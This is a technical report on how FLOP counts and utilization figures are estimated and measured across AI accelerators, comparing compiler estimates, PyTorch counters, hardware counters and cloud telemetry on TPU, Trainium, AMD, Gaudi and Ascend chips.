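A static program estimate can be wrong about how much work an operation does and how often it runs. An execution-weighted estimate takes the number of executions from a recording, so if the recording is complete, only the work per execution can be wrong. XProf's table of operations lists both the work per execution and the number of executions. A runtime count doesn't depend on the program's text, but converting it to FLOP requires knowing the FLOP per event, such as 512 for AMD's matrix counters.

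### What XLA's cost model adds up

XLA walks through the graph of high-level operations and adds up their costs, according to thomasjoerg, in *Cost Models in XLA GPU*, a post about the compiler's GPU version. The compiler mainly uses the result to decide which operations to fuse into one kernel. For this it predicts how long a kernel will take:

predicted time = the larger of (compute time) and (memory time) + launch overhead

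XLA estimates compute time by multiplying the number of floating-point operations by the clock cycles each type takes, then dividing by the number of threads that can work in parallel.

Choosing between two fusions only requires knowing which one is faster, so rough predictions are good enough. In the post's plot of predicted against measured kernel times, most outliers are within one order of magnitude. This isn't an error margin for the FLOP count, because caching can make a time prediction badly wrong even if the operation count behind it is exact.

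Matrix products are the easiest case because, as thomasjoerg notes, the number of multiply-adds is fixed whatever tile size the compiler chooses. The remaining uncertainty is whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two. Two tools from AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, differ on this. Flopscope counts one, according to *flop counting model*, which gives 69 billion operations for the 4,096-wide multiplication, while mechestim counts two, according to *FLOP Counting Model*, which gives 137 billion. When an estimate and a hardware count differ by a factor of almost exactly two, the convention is the first thing to check.

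For element-wise operations, such as adding two matrices, the usual rule counts one operation per entry. Fusion can make the chip perform more. Suppose the compiler fuses an addition into the left-hand input of the 4,096-wide multiplication, and the kernel calculates the output in tiles 128 columns wide. The kernel then needs each entry of the input for 32 different tiles and may repeat the addition each time. This would take 537 million additions instead of 16.8 million, but only 0.4% of the total operations.

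Transcendental functions, such as exponentials, have no agreed FLOP count. The user who started the PyTorch forum thread *On Counting FLOPs/Energy for the Model* assigned 8 FLOP to an exponential and worried that reviewers would object, since an exact calculation could take dozens or hundreds. The paper *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) counts an exponential as 1 FLOP. PyTorch's with_flops option reported 0 in the forum test described earlier.

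The number of FLOP counted for an exponential makes little difference in a language model. Attention computes one exponential for each pair of tokens it compares. When d_k and d_v are both 128, the matrix products take 512 FLOP per pair, so counting an exponential as 8 FLOP adds 1.6% and counting it as 1 FLOP adds 0.2%.

### Loops, branches and custom kernels

Programmers often write a model as a loop over identical layers, so that the compiler has to process only one. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each of which takes 1 TFLOP (a trillion FLOP). An estimate that counts the loop body once gives 1 TFLOP. A recording shows that each operation in the body ran 60 times, so the execution-weighted estimate is 60 TFLOP. The runtime count is also about 60 TFLOP, plus any padding.

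Adding up the rows of XProf's table could count some FLOP twice. OpenXLA lists an operation's time both with and without the operations nested inside it, but doesn't make this distinction for FLOP. If the loop had its own row, and that row included everything in its body, the rows would add up to 120 TFLOP.

If a program fixes the number of times a loop repeats, a compiler can multiply its estimate for the loop body by that number. It can't if the number depends on the data, as in a model that stops early on easy inputs. In that case, a vectorization cost model in LLVM, a compiler toolkit used for many programming languages, uses a default number, as LLVM's *Loop aware cost model/tree building* describes. If the default were 4 and the loop ran 60 times, the estimate would be one fifteenth of the correct value.

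Branches cause a similar problem. Suppose one side of a branch performs 1 TFLOP and the other 0.1, and the program takes the smaller side 90% of the time. The average is 0.19 TFLOP. An estimate that counts only the larger side gives 1 TFLOP, and one that adds both gives 1.1. An execution-weighted estimate gives the correct 0.19, provided the recording lists the operations on each side separately.

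Counting executions doesn't fix the compiler's estimates for custom kernels. According to OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls*, a custom call describes an external operation to the compiler at compile time, and the programmer registers its implementation at run time. The compiler may therefore know the shapes of the kernel's inputs and outputs but not which operations it performs. A kernel that takes two 4,096-wide square matrices and returns a third might multiply them, which takes 137 billion FLOP, or add them, which takes 17 million. If the compiler assigns the kernel a cost of zero, the estimate for 400 executions is still zero. This is why Google warns users about cost-model metrics for such kernels.

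XProf can show more of what happens inside a custom call if the user sets special compiler flags. OpenXLA's *custom call profiling* says the analysis requires XProf 2.24.0 or later, and warns that the Python version on Google's default TPU machines silently limits users to an older JAX release, whose TPU library may not recognise the flags. A successful recording still doesn't supply the missing FLOP formula, which has to come from the kernel's author or from a calibrated hardware counter.

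The description by thomasjoerg doesn't give XLA's rules for loops, branches or custom calls, and a rule for one version or chip might not hold for another. Small test programs can establish the rules for whichever compiler someone is using:

| Part of the program | Test | What XLA's estimate would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | One 4,096-wide multiplication | 137 billion if a multiply-add counts as two, 69 billion if it counts as one |
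| Element-wise operation | Add two 4,096-wide matrices | 16.8 million if each entry counts as one |
| Transcendental function | Exponential of every entry in such a matrix | The cost per exponential, after dividing by 16.8 million |
| Loop | Sixty layers in a loop, then the same layers written out | A 60-fold difference if the estimate counts the body once |
| Branch | One cheap side and one expensive side | Whether the estimate takes one side, the sum or an average |
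| Custom kernel | The same matrix multiplication as a custom call | 137 billion if the compiler has a formula, otherwise zero or a placeholder |

### FlopCounterMode in PyTorch

PyTorch has a second FLOP counter, FlopCounterMode, separate from the profiler's with_flops option. A programmer switches it on around a piece of code and runs the model. The counter intercepts each operator call, looks up the operator's formula in a registry, applies it to the tensor shapes and adds the result to a total.

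If the 60 layers are in an ordinary Python loop, the counter includes every layer's operators and reports 60 TFLOP. For a branch, it includes only the operators on the side that the program takes. Its estimate is therefore execution-weighted, although it counts calls on the host computer instead of executions on the chip.

An operator without a formula adds nothing to PyTorch's total. Programmers can register formulas for their own operators, including custom kernels written in the Triton language. PyTorch rejects a second formula for an operator that already has one, which prevents accidental changes. But it cannot check whether a formula is correct, so someone could register one that always returns zero.

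A FLOP count can also depend on formulas the user supplies. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* adds formulas for operations that PyTorch didn't cover or modelled poorly. For elementwise functions, the researchers count 3 FLOP per entry for a sigmoid and 6 for GELU. For a million entries, their formulas give 1,000,001 FLOP for a mean but 2,000,000 for a sum, although a mean is a sum followed by one division. The exact count for a sum hardly matters for their purpose, which is consistency between the methods they compare. A total built this way is comparable with another paper's only if both use the same formulas.

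The paper is about mixture-of-experts models, whose FLOP are harder to estimate because each token uses only part of the model. A layer might have 64 small networks, called "experts", and use 8 of them for each token. A formula that included all the experts' parameters would overstate the experts' FLOP eightfold.

Even with the right number of experts, the program text doesn't show how many tokens each one will receive. Some programs reserve a fixed number of slots per expert so that the shapes are known in advance. With 8,000 tokens, each expert receives 1,000 on average. If it has 1,250 slots, the chip may multiply all 1,250 rows, including the empty ones, and do 25% more work than the tokens require. A compiler estimate based on those shapes includes this extra work, so it is closer to the hardware count than a formula based on active parameters. If 1,400 tokens are routed to the same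 expert, 150 of them don't fit. When the program drops these tokens, the formula includes work that the chip never does.

### Recomputation in training

The backward pass usually takes twice as many FLOP as the forward pass because each matrix product in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W to get Y. The backward pass needs one product to compute the gradient for W and another to compute the gradient for X. Each takes 2 × M × N × K FLOP, the same as the forward product.

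If the 60 TFLOP in the loop example are for the forward pass, the backward pass takes 120 and the whole step takes 180. Recomputing the forward pass for every layer adds another 60, bringing the total to 240 TFLOP. This raises the count per parameter and token by a third, from 6 FLOP to about 8. Recomputing only half of the layers would add a sixth.

The factor of 6 also assumes that the program trains every layer. *Resource-efficient Layer-wise Federated Self-supervised Learning* (2024), which trains a model layer by layer, uses the usual 2:1 ratio of backward to forward operations for active layers and counts only the forward pass for frozen ones. If the first 30 of the 60 layers were frozen, a training step would take 120 TFLOP instead of 180.

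A fused attention kernel can recompute intermediate results even when the programmer hasn't asked for recomputation elsewhere. The forward pass has two large matrix products, one to compare tokens and one to combine the results. To save memory, some kernels discard the comparison's output and recompute it in the backward pass, which then has five products instead of four. An estimate that counts the backward pass as twice the forward pass therefore includes only six of the seven products.

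A formula can also overcount the operations in attention. In most language models, each token attends only to earlier ones, so about half of the comparisons are unnecessary. For 8,192 tokens and d_k and d_v of 128, a formula based on the full shapes gives 34 billion FLOP per head in the forward pass, while a kernel that skips the unnecessary blocks does little more than 17 billion. A hardware counter would show this saving, but a formula would have to include it explicitly.

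### Measured differences

Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) compared FLOP estimates with hardware counts for five models in *Pagoda*. They estimated each layer's FLOP from its shapes, then ran the models on an Nvidia RTX 3090 and read the counters with Nsight Compute. They tested only inference and profiled 20 batches of each model.

| Model | Estimate (billion FLOP) | Hardware count (billion FLOP) | Estimate relative to count |
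|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 526.63 | 579.89 | 9.2% lower |
| MobileNetv3 (images) | 29.31 | 46.44 | 36.9% lower |
| YOLO-v8n (object detection) | 565.75 | 545.09 | 3.8% higher |
| LSTM (next word) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 6.3% lower |
| BERT Large (text) | 5,064.72 | 5,835.23 | 13.2% lower |

MobileNet has the largest error, with the GPU doing 58% more arithmetic than estimated, because many of its layers are small. In 10 of its 15 main blocks, the number of channels isn't a multiple of 64, while the GPU software works in tiles of 64 or 128. A layer with 40 channels in a tile of 64, for example, would waste 37.5% of the arithmetic. To test this explanation, the researchers changed one layer so that its channels filled the tiles, and the estimate came within 6% of the count.

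For YOLO, the estimate is higher than the count, which padding can't explain. The estimate includes operations for activation functions, whereas the count includes only additions, multiplications and multiply-adds, so the difference could come from activation functions that the hardware computes in other ways. The GPU library may also have used a convolution method that needs fewer multiplications.

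The hardware count also depends on assumptions. Prashanthi and colleagues multiplied the reading for matrix instructions by 2,048, their figure for this GPU generation. If some kernels used matrix instructions of a different size, the count for those kernels would be wrong by the ratio of the sizes. They also assume that a model's FLOP don't change with the hardware. This is reasonable for the estimate, but the waste in MobileNet comes from tile sizes, which might differ on another chip or with another library.

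For training, *AIPerf* (2020) compared three ways of counting ResNet-50's operations. The forward pass took about 1.00 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per epoch (one pass through the training data) by analysis, 0.997 × 10¹⁶ by TensorFlow's profiler, and 1.02 × 10¹⁶ by Nvidia's nvprof, which reads hardware counters. The counts for the backward pass differed more, with 1.95 × 10¹⁶ by analysis and 2.10 × 10¹⁶ by nvprof. TensorFlow's profiler gave no figure for the backward pass. In total, the hardware count was about 6% above the analysis.

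These results also support the 2:1 ratio. The backward pass took 2.06 times as many FLOP as the forward pass when measured with nvprof, and 1.95 times as many when calculated analytically. A ratio slightly below 2 makes sense because the first layer has no earlier layer to pass a correction to, so its backward pass needs only one product.

Neither study tested a mixture-of-experts model or isolated a custom attention kernel, and both used Nvidia's counters, so their error sizes shouldn't be applied to TPUs or Instinct chips without a new test. Such a test would be fairly easy on a TPU, because XProf's roofline chart shows both compiler-based and counter-based points. Comparing individual operations is harder on a GPU, where one operation can become several kernels and several operations can become one kernel. A kernel's hardware count may therefore not correspond to a single compiler estimate.

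### Counts that are partly estimates

A reported "hardware count" for a long run may be an extrapolation. *HPC AI500* (2020) found the overhead of profiling a whole training session with nvprof too high, so it counted the FLOP on part of the training data and multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images processed. *Deep Learning at 15PF* (2017) used an Intel emulator to count the operations on one node of a supercomputer and multiplied by the number of nodes. The emulator excluded the parts of vector instructions that a mask had switched off, but AMD's profiler counts them.

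Both methods assume that every step does the same amount of work. This is reasonable for an image model with fixed-size inputs, but riskier for a mixture-of-experts model without fixed slots or a language model whose context length varies, because later steps can take more or fewer FLOP than the measured step.

Counter readings also depend on how the chip maker counts operations. *Applying the Roofline model for Deep Learning performance optimizations* (2020) calculated FLOP on Intel processors by multiplying counter readings by 8 or 16, depending on the width of the instruction. The researchers worried that a multiply-add, which does twice as much arithmetic, would count only once, so they checked the method against assembly code with a known number of operations. The method was accurate, so the counter must have risen by two for each multiply-add. They also ran each program again without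 the main calculation and subtracted that reading to remove the framework's own arithmetic from the count. Someone reading the counter from outside the program can't easily make this correction.

### The case for each method

Anyone with the program can reproduce an estimate. It is the same for a given model on a TPU, an Instinct chip or a laptop, as long as the formulas stay the same, and it doesn't penalise a developer whose chip pads small matrices. It can also be calculated before the work begins, so it can be used to prevent an overrun, whereas a hardware counter can only show one afterwards. AIcrowd's mechestim, for example, compares the estimated count for each operation with the remaining budget and doesn't run the operation if the budget is too small.

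The main weakness of a compiler estimate is that it describes only the program someone supplied. If a developer gave an auditor the code for a 10-billion-parameter model but trained a larger one, the estimate would be wrong for the actual training run, even though the auditor could reproduce it. A hardware count covers whatever ran while the counter was on and doesn't require the source code. But it also includes wasted operations, so a developer training the same model could cross a legal threshold with one library and stay below it with another.

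| Question | Most suitable method |
|---|---|
| How much arithmetic does a planned model need? | Static program estimate, with known loop lengths |
| How much arithmetic did a known program request? | Execution-weighted estimate |
| How much arithmetic did the chip execute? | Runtime count |

An auditor who suspects undeclared work would need both an estimate and a count. If the estimate for the declared program is 100 units and the counters show 200, the chip probably did other work too. Smaller amounts are harder to detect. BERT's count was 15% above its estimate with no undeclared work running, so an undeclared job that added 10% could look like ordinary overhead unless the auditor had first measured the declared program alone on the same chip and software.

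## What utilization and an operation mean on different chips

Two chips can do the same multiplication and show different utilizations and operation counts, even if both profilers work as documented, because the tools define utilization and operations differently. Some tools, for example, count the empty parts of a matrix unit as work.

The table below compares one utilization figure and one operation count for each chip. The utilization figure covers the matrix unit if the maker defines such a figure, and otherwise the whole core or chip.

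| Chip | Reading | Numerator | Denominator | Time window | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct | MFMA Utilization | Cycles in which the matrix units were busy | Total compute-unit cycles | One kernel | Hardware counters |
| AMD Instinct | Matrix operation count | 512 × counter reading | None | One kernel or a chosen period | Hardware counters |
| Google TPU | MXU utilization in the Utilization Viewer | Matmul instructions | Cycles / 8 | The recording | Hardware counters |
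| Google TPU | FLOP rate in XProf | Compiler's FLOP estimate | Measured time | The recording | Compiler and trace |
| AWS Trainium | neuroncore_utilization | Not defined | Not defined | Five seconds by default | Not documented |
| AWS Trainium | flops in neuron-monitor | Floating-point operations | Seconds | Five seconds by default | Not documented |
| Intel Gaudi | Utilization in hl-smi | Busy time (Intel's guide) or power above idle (Linux driver) | One second, or the range from idle to maximum power | One second, or one power reading | Unclear which of the two |
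| Intel Gaudi | Operation count | None available | None available | None available | None available |
| Huawei Ascend | Cube ratio in msprof | Cycles spent on Cube instructions | All cycles the cores spent on the task | One task | Cycle counts |
| Huawei Ascend | cube_fops in msprof | Floating-point operations "of the Cube type" | None | One task or one sampling period | Not documented |

The time window alone can change a utilization percentage tenfold. Suppose a program runs one 10-millisecond kernel in every 100 milliseconds, and the matrix units are busy for 8 of those 10 milliseconds. AMD's and Huawei's figures are both 80%, because they cover only the kernel. A TPU recording of the whole period gives 8%. hl-smi gives 10% if it works as Intel describes, because the chip was running a kernel for a tenth of the time.

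AMD's *Profile mode* documentation warns that ROCm Compute Profiler runs kernels one at a time, so AMD's 80% figure also describes a kernel running alone on the GPU.

### Misleading names

Google's monitoring tools report "TensorCore utilization" for TPUs. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* defines a TensorCore as one or more matrix units together with a vector unit and a scalar unit, so the percentage may include work other than matrix operations. On an Nvidia GPU, the term "Tensor Core" refers to the matrix unit alone.

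Google defines this percentage in two ways. Google Cloud's *Monitor Cloud TPU VMs* defines it as the number of TensorCore operations performed in a sample period, divided by the number that the chip supports in that time. *TPU Monitoring Library* describes it as the percentage of operations that are TensorCore operations. The second definition is probably just careless wording, because taken literally it would give 100% for a chip that did only TensorCore operations, however slowly it did them.

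The library measures for 10 microseconds in every second, and users can't change this rate. An hour of readings therefore covers only 36 milliseconds of activity. That is enough for a decent average. If the core is busy in half of the readings, the standard error after an hour is about 0.8 percentage points, unless the readings keep falling on the same part of a training step.

The library also reports a "duty cycle", the percentage of time the chip spent running compiled programs. By default it covers the last five seconds. A program waiting for data from memory still counts as running, so the duty cycle can be 100% while the matrix unit is idle.

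AMD's GPU_MMA_ACTIVITY field also has a misleading name. "MMA" usually stands for matrix multiply-accumulate, but according to AMD's *List of Available Metrics*, the field measures activity in the multimedia engines, which process video. AMD deprecated the field in driver version 6.14.14.

### A multiplication that doesn't fit

The 4,096-wide multiplication fits neatly into every matrix unit described so far. A narrower one doesn't. If A is still 4,096 × 4,096 but B has only 100 columns, so that M = K = 4,096 and N = 100, the mathematics needs:

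2 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 100 = 3,355,443,200 FLOP

This is the useful work, which is also what MFU counts.

A matrix unit that works in fixed blocks has to round N up and fill the remaining columns with zeros. The table shows the result if N lies across the width of the block or array.

| Chip | Block or array | N becomes | Billion FLOP executed | Multiple of the useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300 series, with 16 × 16 matrix instructions | 16 × 16 | 112 | 3.76 | 1.12 |
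| Original Ascend 910 | 16 × 16 | 112 | 3.76 | 1.12 |
| TPU generations before v6e | 128 × 128 | 128 | 4.29 | 1.28 |
| Trainium | 128 lanes | 128 | 4.29 | 1.28 |
| Gaudi 2, joined into one array | 1,024 × 128 | 128 | 4.29 | 1.28 |
| Gaudi 2, as two arrays | 256 × 256 each | 256 | 8.59 | 2.56 |
| TPU v6e and v7 | 256 × 256 | 256 | 8.59 | 2.56 |

Having several arrays doesn't change these multiples. For example, Google Cloud's *TPU v6e* lists two matrix units per chip. Each unit could take half the rows of A, but both would still have 156 empty columns.

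Real software may divide the work differently. AMD also has matrix instructions for 32 × 32 blocks, which would round N up to 128. A library might also use 128-column tiles even when the instructions work on smaller blocks. The Nvidia software that wasted arithmetic on MobileNet did this.

On a TPU, the compiler could avoid the padding by swapping the matrices. The array normally holds blocks of B, according to slides by Norrie and Patil (2020). To swap them, the compiler would calculate the transposed result, keeping blocks of A in the array and streaming the 100 columns of B through it. A divides evenly into 128 × 128 blocks, so the array would do only the useful 3.36 billion FLOP.

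But leaving out the padding might not be any faster. If the array can load one row of a block per tick, each new block of A takes 128 ticks to load, while streaming B through it takes only 100. Even if the chip loads the next block during the multiplication, the array has to wait for 28 of every 128 ticks. Either way, it would do useful work at 78% of its peak rate, but an operation counter would show 28% more operations with padding.

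Assuming N stays across the width of the array, the tools fall into these groups:

| What the reading reflects | Readings |
|---|---|
| Useful work, 3.36 billion FLOP | XLA's estimate in XProf, PyTorch's with_flops, Huawei's operator_mfu, model_flops in Neuron Explorer |
| Padded work | AMD's matrix operation counter, the TPU's count_matmul after calibration, probably raw_flops in Neuron Explorer |
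| Busy time only | MFMA Utilization, Huawei's Cube ratio, the TPU's duty cycle, Gaudi's traces, hl-smi as Intel describes it |
| Unknown | flops in neuron-monitor, Huawei's cube_fops |

On an AMD chip with 16 × 16 blocks, the operation counter should rise by 7,340,032, which is 3.76 billion FLOP divided by 512. The useful work alone would raise it by 6,553,600. On a TPU, if each instruction keeps the array busy for eight ticks, count_matmul should rise by 16,384 with a 128 × 128 array and by 8,192 with a 256 × 256 array. The larger array performs twice as many operations with half as many instructions.

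### Busy arrays and idle threads

A systolic array can be busy all the time and do little useful work because all its cells advance together. Cells without useful data multiply by zero, and the array takes as long as it would if it were full. For example, when a matrix with 100 columns (N = 100) runs on a 256 × 256 array, 61% of the array's columns hold only zeros. The TPU's MXU utilization can still reach 100% because OpenXLA's formula counts instructions regardless of how much of the array they fill.

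Rows can be empty too. When a language model generates text for a single user, A may have only one row. If each matmul instruction handles eight rows, seven of them are empty. With the empty columns as well, less than 5% of the array's operations are useful.

Google's designers took such losses into account. Norrie and Patil compare designs with the same peak rate and report that four 128 × 128 arrays reach about 1.6 times the utilization of one 256 × 256 array. Sixteen 64 × 64 arrays reach only 1.7 times, and smaller arrays do less arithmetic with each number they fetch. Google used 128 × 128 arrays at the time but has since moved to 256 × 256. If a developer moves the N = 100 multiplication from a TPU v5e to a v6e, MXU utilization can stay at 100% while the useful share of the array's work falls from 78% to 39%.

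The same matrix can produce a different kind of error on a SIMT chip. Suppose a program on an AMD GPU adds a number to each entry of the 4,096 × 100 result, and each wavefront of 64 threads handles part of one row. Each row needs two wavefronts, and only 36 threads are active in the second. The chip performs 409,600 additions, but AMD's profiler reports 524,288 because it also counts the threads that the execution mask turns off.

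That is also 1.28 times the useful work, but here the hardware never performed the extra operations. The empty cells of a systolic array do multiply zeros, so a count that includes those multiplications correctly measures what the hardware did. A programmer can avoid the SIMT error in this example by treating the result as one long list, which fills exactly 6,400 wavefronts.

Memory can make the percentages diverge further. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, list a peak of 197 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 819 billion bytes per second for the TPU v5e. In bfloat16, the three matrices take up about 35 million bytes, so moving them takes at least 43 microseconds. The array needs only 22 microseconds for the padded multiplication. If a program repeats this step and the chip moves data while it calculates, the same chip has three different utilizations:

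- 100% by duty cycle, because the program never stops running
- 51% by busy time of the matrix unit
- 40% by useful FLOP divided by peak

### Sparse, scaled, integer and emulated arithmetic

In all the examples so far, it was clear what counted as one operation, but it is less clear in four cases that are common on newer chips.

With 2:4 sparsity, the chip skips half of the multiplications. If A has the required pattern of zeros, the N = 100 example takes 1.68 billion FLOP instead of 3.36 billion for the same result. Makers that advertise a sparse peak usually count the skipped operations, which makes it twice the dense peak. A tool that counts only executed operations and divides by the sparse peak therefore shows at most 50% utilization. A tool that counts the skipped operations but divides by the dense peak can show 200%.

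These doubled peaks can easily end up in comparisons. Golden and colleagues give the A100's peak as 624 trillion FLOP/s, whereas Lee and colleagues use 312 trillion for bfloat16. The higher figure matches both the A100's sparse 16-bit peak and its dense 8-bit integer peak, and the table doesn't specify which it is. The 197 trillion for the TPU v5e is a dense 16-bit figure. Dividing 624 by 197 makes the A100's peak 3.2 times the TPU's, but the ratio is 1.6 when both figures are dense 16-bit peaks.

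Block-scaled formats store numbers in 4, 6 or 8 bits, with one scale factor shared by each block of, for example, 32 numbers. Multiplying two such blocks and adding up the products takes 64 FLOP. The chip must also combine the two scale factors and apply the result to the sum. If each of these two steps counts as one operation, scaling adds about 3%, or 105 million operations in the N = 100 example. The usual peak formula leaves out the scaling operations because it counts only multiply-add cells.

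A "4-bit model" may not use 4-bit arithmetic. Some software stores the weights in 4 bits to save memory and expands them to 16 bits before multiplying. The number of operations stays the same, but the 16-bit counter records them, so utilization should be calculated against the chip's 16-bit peak.

An 8-bit integer version of the example takes 3.36 billion operations but, strictly speaking, no FLOPs, because these are integer rather than floating-point operations. AMD's profiler lists them separately, in billions of integer operations per second, so adding up only the FLOP rows would miss them. Chipmakers' peak integer rates normally count a multiply-add as two operations. A tool that counted it as one, as AMD does for integer instructions on its vector units, could never show more than 50% of such a peak.

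Emulation can change the count much more. The TPU matrix unit that Norrie and Patil describe multiplies only bfloat16 numbers, which have eight significant bits, including one that isn't stored. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24. Software can split it into three bfloat16 pieces:

a = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ and b = b₁ + b₂ + b₃

Multiplying these out gives nine products. The three smallest hardly affect the result, so software can drop them and keep six. The N = 100 example then takes 20.1 billion bfloat16 FLOP, or 25.8 billion with padding to 128 columns. A compiler that counts the requested 32-bit multiplication would still report 3.36 billion.

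Even with a known peak, utilization depends on which operations a tool counts. A fully busy chip shows at most 17% if the tool divides the 32-bit operations by the bfloat16 peak, but 100% if it divides the bfloat16 operations by that peak. Software can also emulate 64-bit floating point with 8-bit integer products, so a floating-point counter may record none of the matrix multiplications that produce a user's floating-point results.

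### Studies on several makers' chips

No published study seems to have run one workload on several makers' chips and compared the operation counts from their hardware counters. The closest is by Golden and colleagues, who tested Llama language models and individual operators on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Intel and three smaller makers. They measured running time and, where possible, power, temperature and memory use.

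They list compute utilization as available on every platform except Groq's, but with "differing definitions". For example, Nvidia's figure refers to its multiprocessors, while Cerebras's refers to FLOP. The time between readings ranged from 1 millisecond to 10 minutes, so they often repeated a short operation in a loop until the tool registered its peak power.

Even finding out what each tool offers was difficult. According to the paper's table, Gaudi doesn't provide the duration of individual kernels, but according to the text, it does. The text is probably right, because Intel's profiler records when each operation ran.

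Other researchers avoid the problem by calculating the FLOP themselves, as Lee and colleagues did when they compared Gaudi 2 with the A100. *Democratizing AI* (2025) did the same for language-model training on three supercomputers: Perlmutter and Alps, which have Nvidia chips, and Frontier, which has AMD chips. It averaged the time of the last eight of ten training steps and took the FLOP from a formula for the model, so the FLOP count means the same thing on every machine.

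Dividing by the advertised peak is still a problem, because chips differ in how close they can get to it. On Frontier, the researchers could sustain at most 125 trillion FLOP/s on one die in a plain matrix multiplication, or 65% of the advertised 191.5 trillion. For the chips in Alps, they quote an Nvidia guide that gives 813 trillion, or 82% of the advertised peak. A program that reaches 50% of the advertised peak on both machines therefore runs at 77% of the achievable speed on Frontier but only 61% on Alps.

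Someone could compare the counters directly with a small experiment, running the example with every N from 1 to 512 on each chip and plotting the operation count against N. The plot would be a straight line if the tool counts only useful work, or a staircase if it also counts padding. The width of each step would be the block size that the hardware and its software used.

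## Chips whose maker also runs the measurements

Google designs the TPU, installs it in its own data centres, writes its compiler and profiler, and stores many of the readings. Amazon does the same with Trainium. In each case, one company can decide what a reading means, who receives it and how long to keep it. When a cloud company buys AMD chips, AMD defines the counters and the cloud company runs the machines, so neither makes all of these decisions. TPU and Trainium customers still have some control over the readings, because the monitoring software runs on the machines they rent.

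### From a TPU to Google's dashboard

A TPU customer rents a virtual machine (VM) with chips attached. Google Cloud's *Monitor TPU VMs* describes the AI Telemetry Collector, a program inside the VM that gathers readings. The collector gets the duty cycle and memory use from LibTPU, Google's library containing the compiler and runtime, but only while a program is using the chip. It reads TensorCore utilization directly from the device, whether or not a program is running.

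The collector then labels each reading with the customer's project and machine, and converts internal metric names into standard ones. According to Chatterjee and Nasiri's *Stop Training Blind*, it sends the results to Monarch, Google's global monitoring database. Customers see them in Google's Cloud Monitoring service and can also copy them to their own database.

The customer can break this chain deliberately, with one command that stops the collector, or by accident. Anyone who adds a second destination has to list Google's again because the new list replaces the old one, and Google Cloud warns that leaving it out cuts off Cloud Monitoring. The collector starts automatically on Google's own operating-system images, but customers who build their own image have to install it. A month without readings could therefore mean that the chips were idle or that nobody was collecting readings.

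Google defines its TPU metrics and can change how LibTPU calculates the duty cycle in any release. Most of the metrics for TPU VMs are still in beta. Google Cloud also lists a duty cycle metric under another prefix, with the same definition but marked as generally available. An auditor whose records switched from one name to the other would have to find out whether the calculation had also changed.

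### Four busy chips at 15%

The tpu-info command shows LibTPU's readings in a terminal. Google Cloud's *Monitor with tpu-info CLI* gives an example in which four TPU v6e chips each have a duty cycle of 100% but TensorCore utilization between 14.6% and 15.2%. Multiplying the peak rate by the duty cycle would give a FLOP estimate almost seven times as high as multiplying it by TensorCore utilization. Chatterjee and Nasiri suggest an alert when TensorCore utilization falls below 70% during training, which all four chips would trigger.

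Google also reports "utilized chips", the sum of the fractional utilization of all active chips, but doesn't specify which measure of utilization it uses. For the chips in the example, the sum is 4.0 by duty cycle and 0.6 by TensorCore utilization.

These are all current values, not running totals. Google Cloud's cumulative records for TPUs cover only data transfers and network delays. To estimate a month's FLOP, a customer has to average the percentage over the month and multiply it by the peak rate and the time. The customer can also change the period over which LibTPU measures the duty cycle.

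LibTPU's TPU-Z module, which programmers use to find out why a program has frozen, takes a snapshot of every core. According to Google Cloud, the snapshot includes a "fingerprint" of the running program. This could help an auditor more than the more obvious readings. If a developer claimed that 1,000 chips were working on one training run, matching fingerprints would support the claim. But Google doesn't explain how it calculates the fingerprint, so recompiling the same model might change it.

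### The FLOP reading that CloudWatch leaves out

Trainium's readings also start on the customer's machine, where neuron-monitor collects them. If the customer uses Kubernetes to distribute programs across many machines, an agent takes the readings from neuron-monitor, works out which program used each core, and sends them to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service.

AWS's *Amazon EKS and Kubernetes Container Insights with enhanced observability metrics* lists core utilization, memory use, errors and the time each execution takes, but no FLOP metric. Container Insights therefore lacks the reading closest to a continuous compute meter. Customers can save that reading in other ways, such as with Bindplane, which collects both FLOPS and utilization from Trainium.

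AWS's monitoring service, CloudWatch, provides more detail about Nvidia's chips than about AWS's own. It shows the utilization of the matrix units separately for Nvidia GPUs, but only the utilization of whole cores for Trainium.

AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch Container Insights now supports Neuron UltraServers on Amazon EKS* (2025) announced combined metrics for UltraServers, groups of Trainium machines that work as one. Combined metrics are convenient, but an average hides differences between machines, so two at 80% and two idle look the same as four at 40%.

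| Step | TPU | Trainium | Who could change or withhold the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | The chip and LibTPU | The chip, driver and Neuron runtime | The maker, and on Trainium perhaps a customer who modifies the open-source driver |
| Defining | Google Cloud's documentation | AWS's documentation | The maker |
| Collecting | AI Telemetry Collector | neuron-monitor and the CloudWatch agent | The customer, or the maker through an update |
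| Storing | Monarch | CloudWatch | The maker |
| Displaying | Cloud Monitoring | CloudWatch | The maker |

TPU customers choose where to save detailed profiles, and can use a storage bucket in Google's cloud. They then set the permissions and can share a link with Google's engineers, according to Google Cloud.

### What the operator sees

An operator such as Google or Amazon knows things that a customer can't learn from a dashboard, including how many chips other customers are using and how much electricity a building draws. It also records which chips each customer rented, even if the customer switches off the collector.

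But a cloud company may not see much of what happens inside the machines it rents out. Ragab explains in *Capturing GPU Telemetry on the Amazon EC2 Accelerated Computing Instances* that AWS passes the whole GPU through to the customer's machine, so most errors there aren't directly visible to the AWS software underneath. He is writing about Nvidia GPUs, and AWS may have better access to Trainium.

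Google can see far more of its own work because it runs the scheduler, the compiler and the programs. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, a paper by Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues for the MLSys 2026 conference, describes how Google measures the efficiency of the TPUs that run its internal workloads.

### ML Productivity Goodput

Wongpanich and colleagues argue that the usual measures track how busy chips are rather than how much useful work they do. Occupancy, the share of chips allocated to jobs, can be high while the chips wait for data. The duty cycle doesn't reflect how fully the matrix units are used, and redundant calculations raise it as much as useful ones. Spare capacity can also mislead, because a job that needs 4,000 connected chips can't use 4,000 free ones scattered across several data centres.

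Their alternative, ML Productivity Goodput (MPG), is the product of three ratios:

MPG = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

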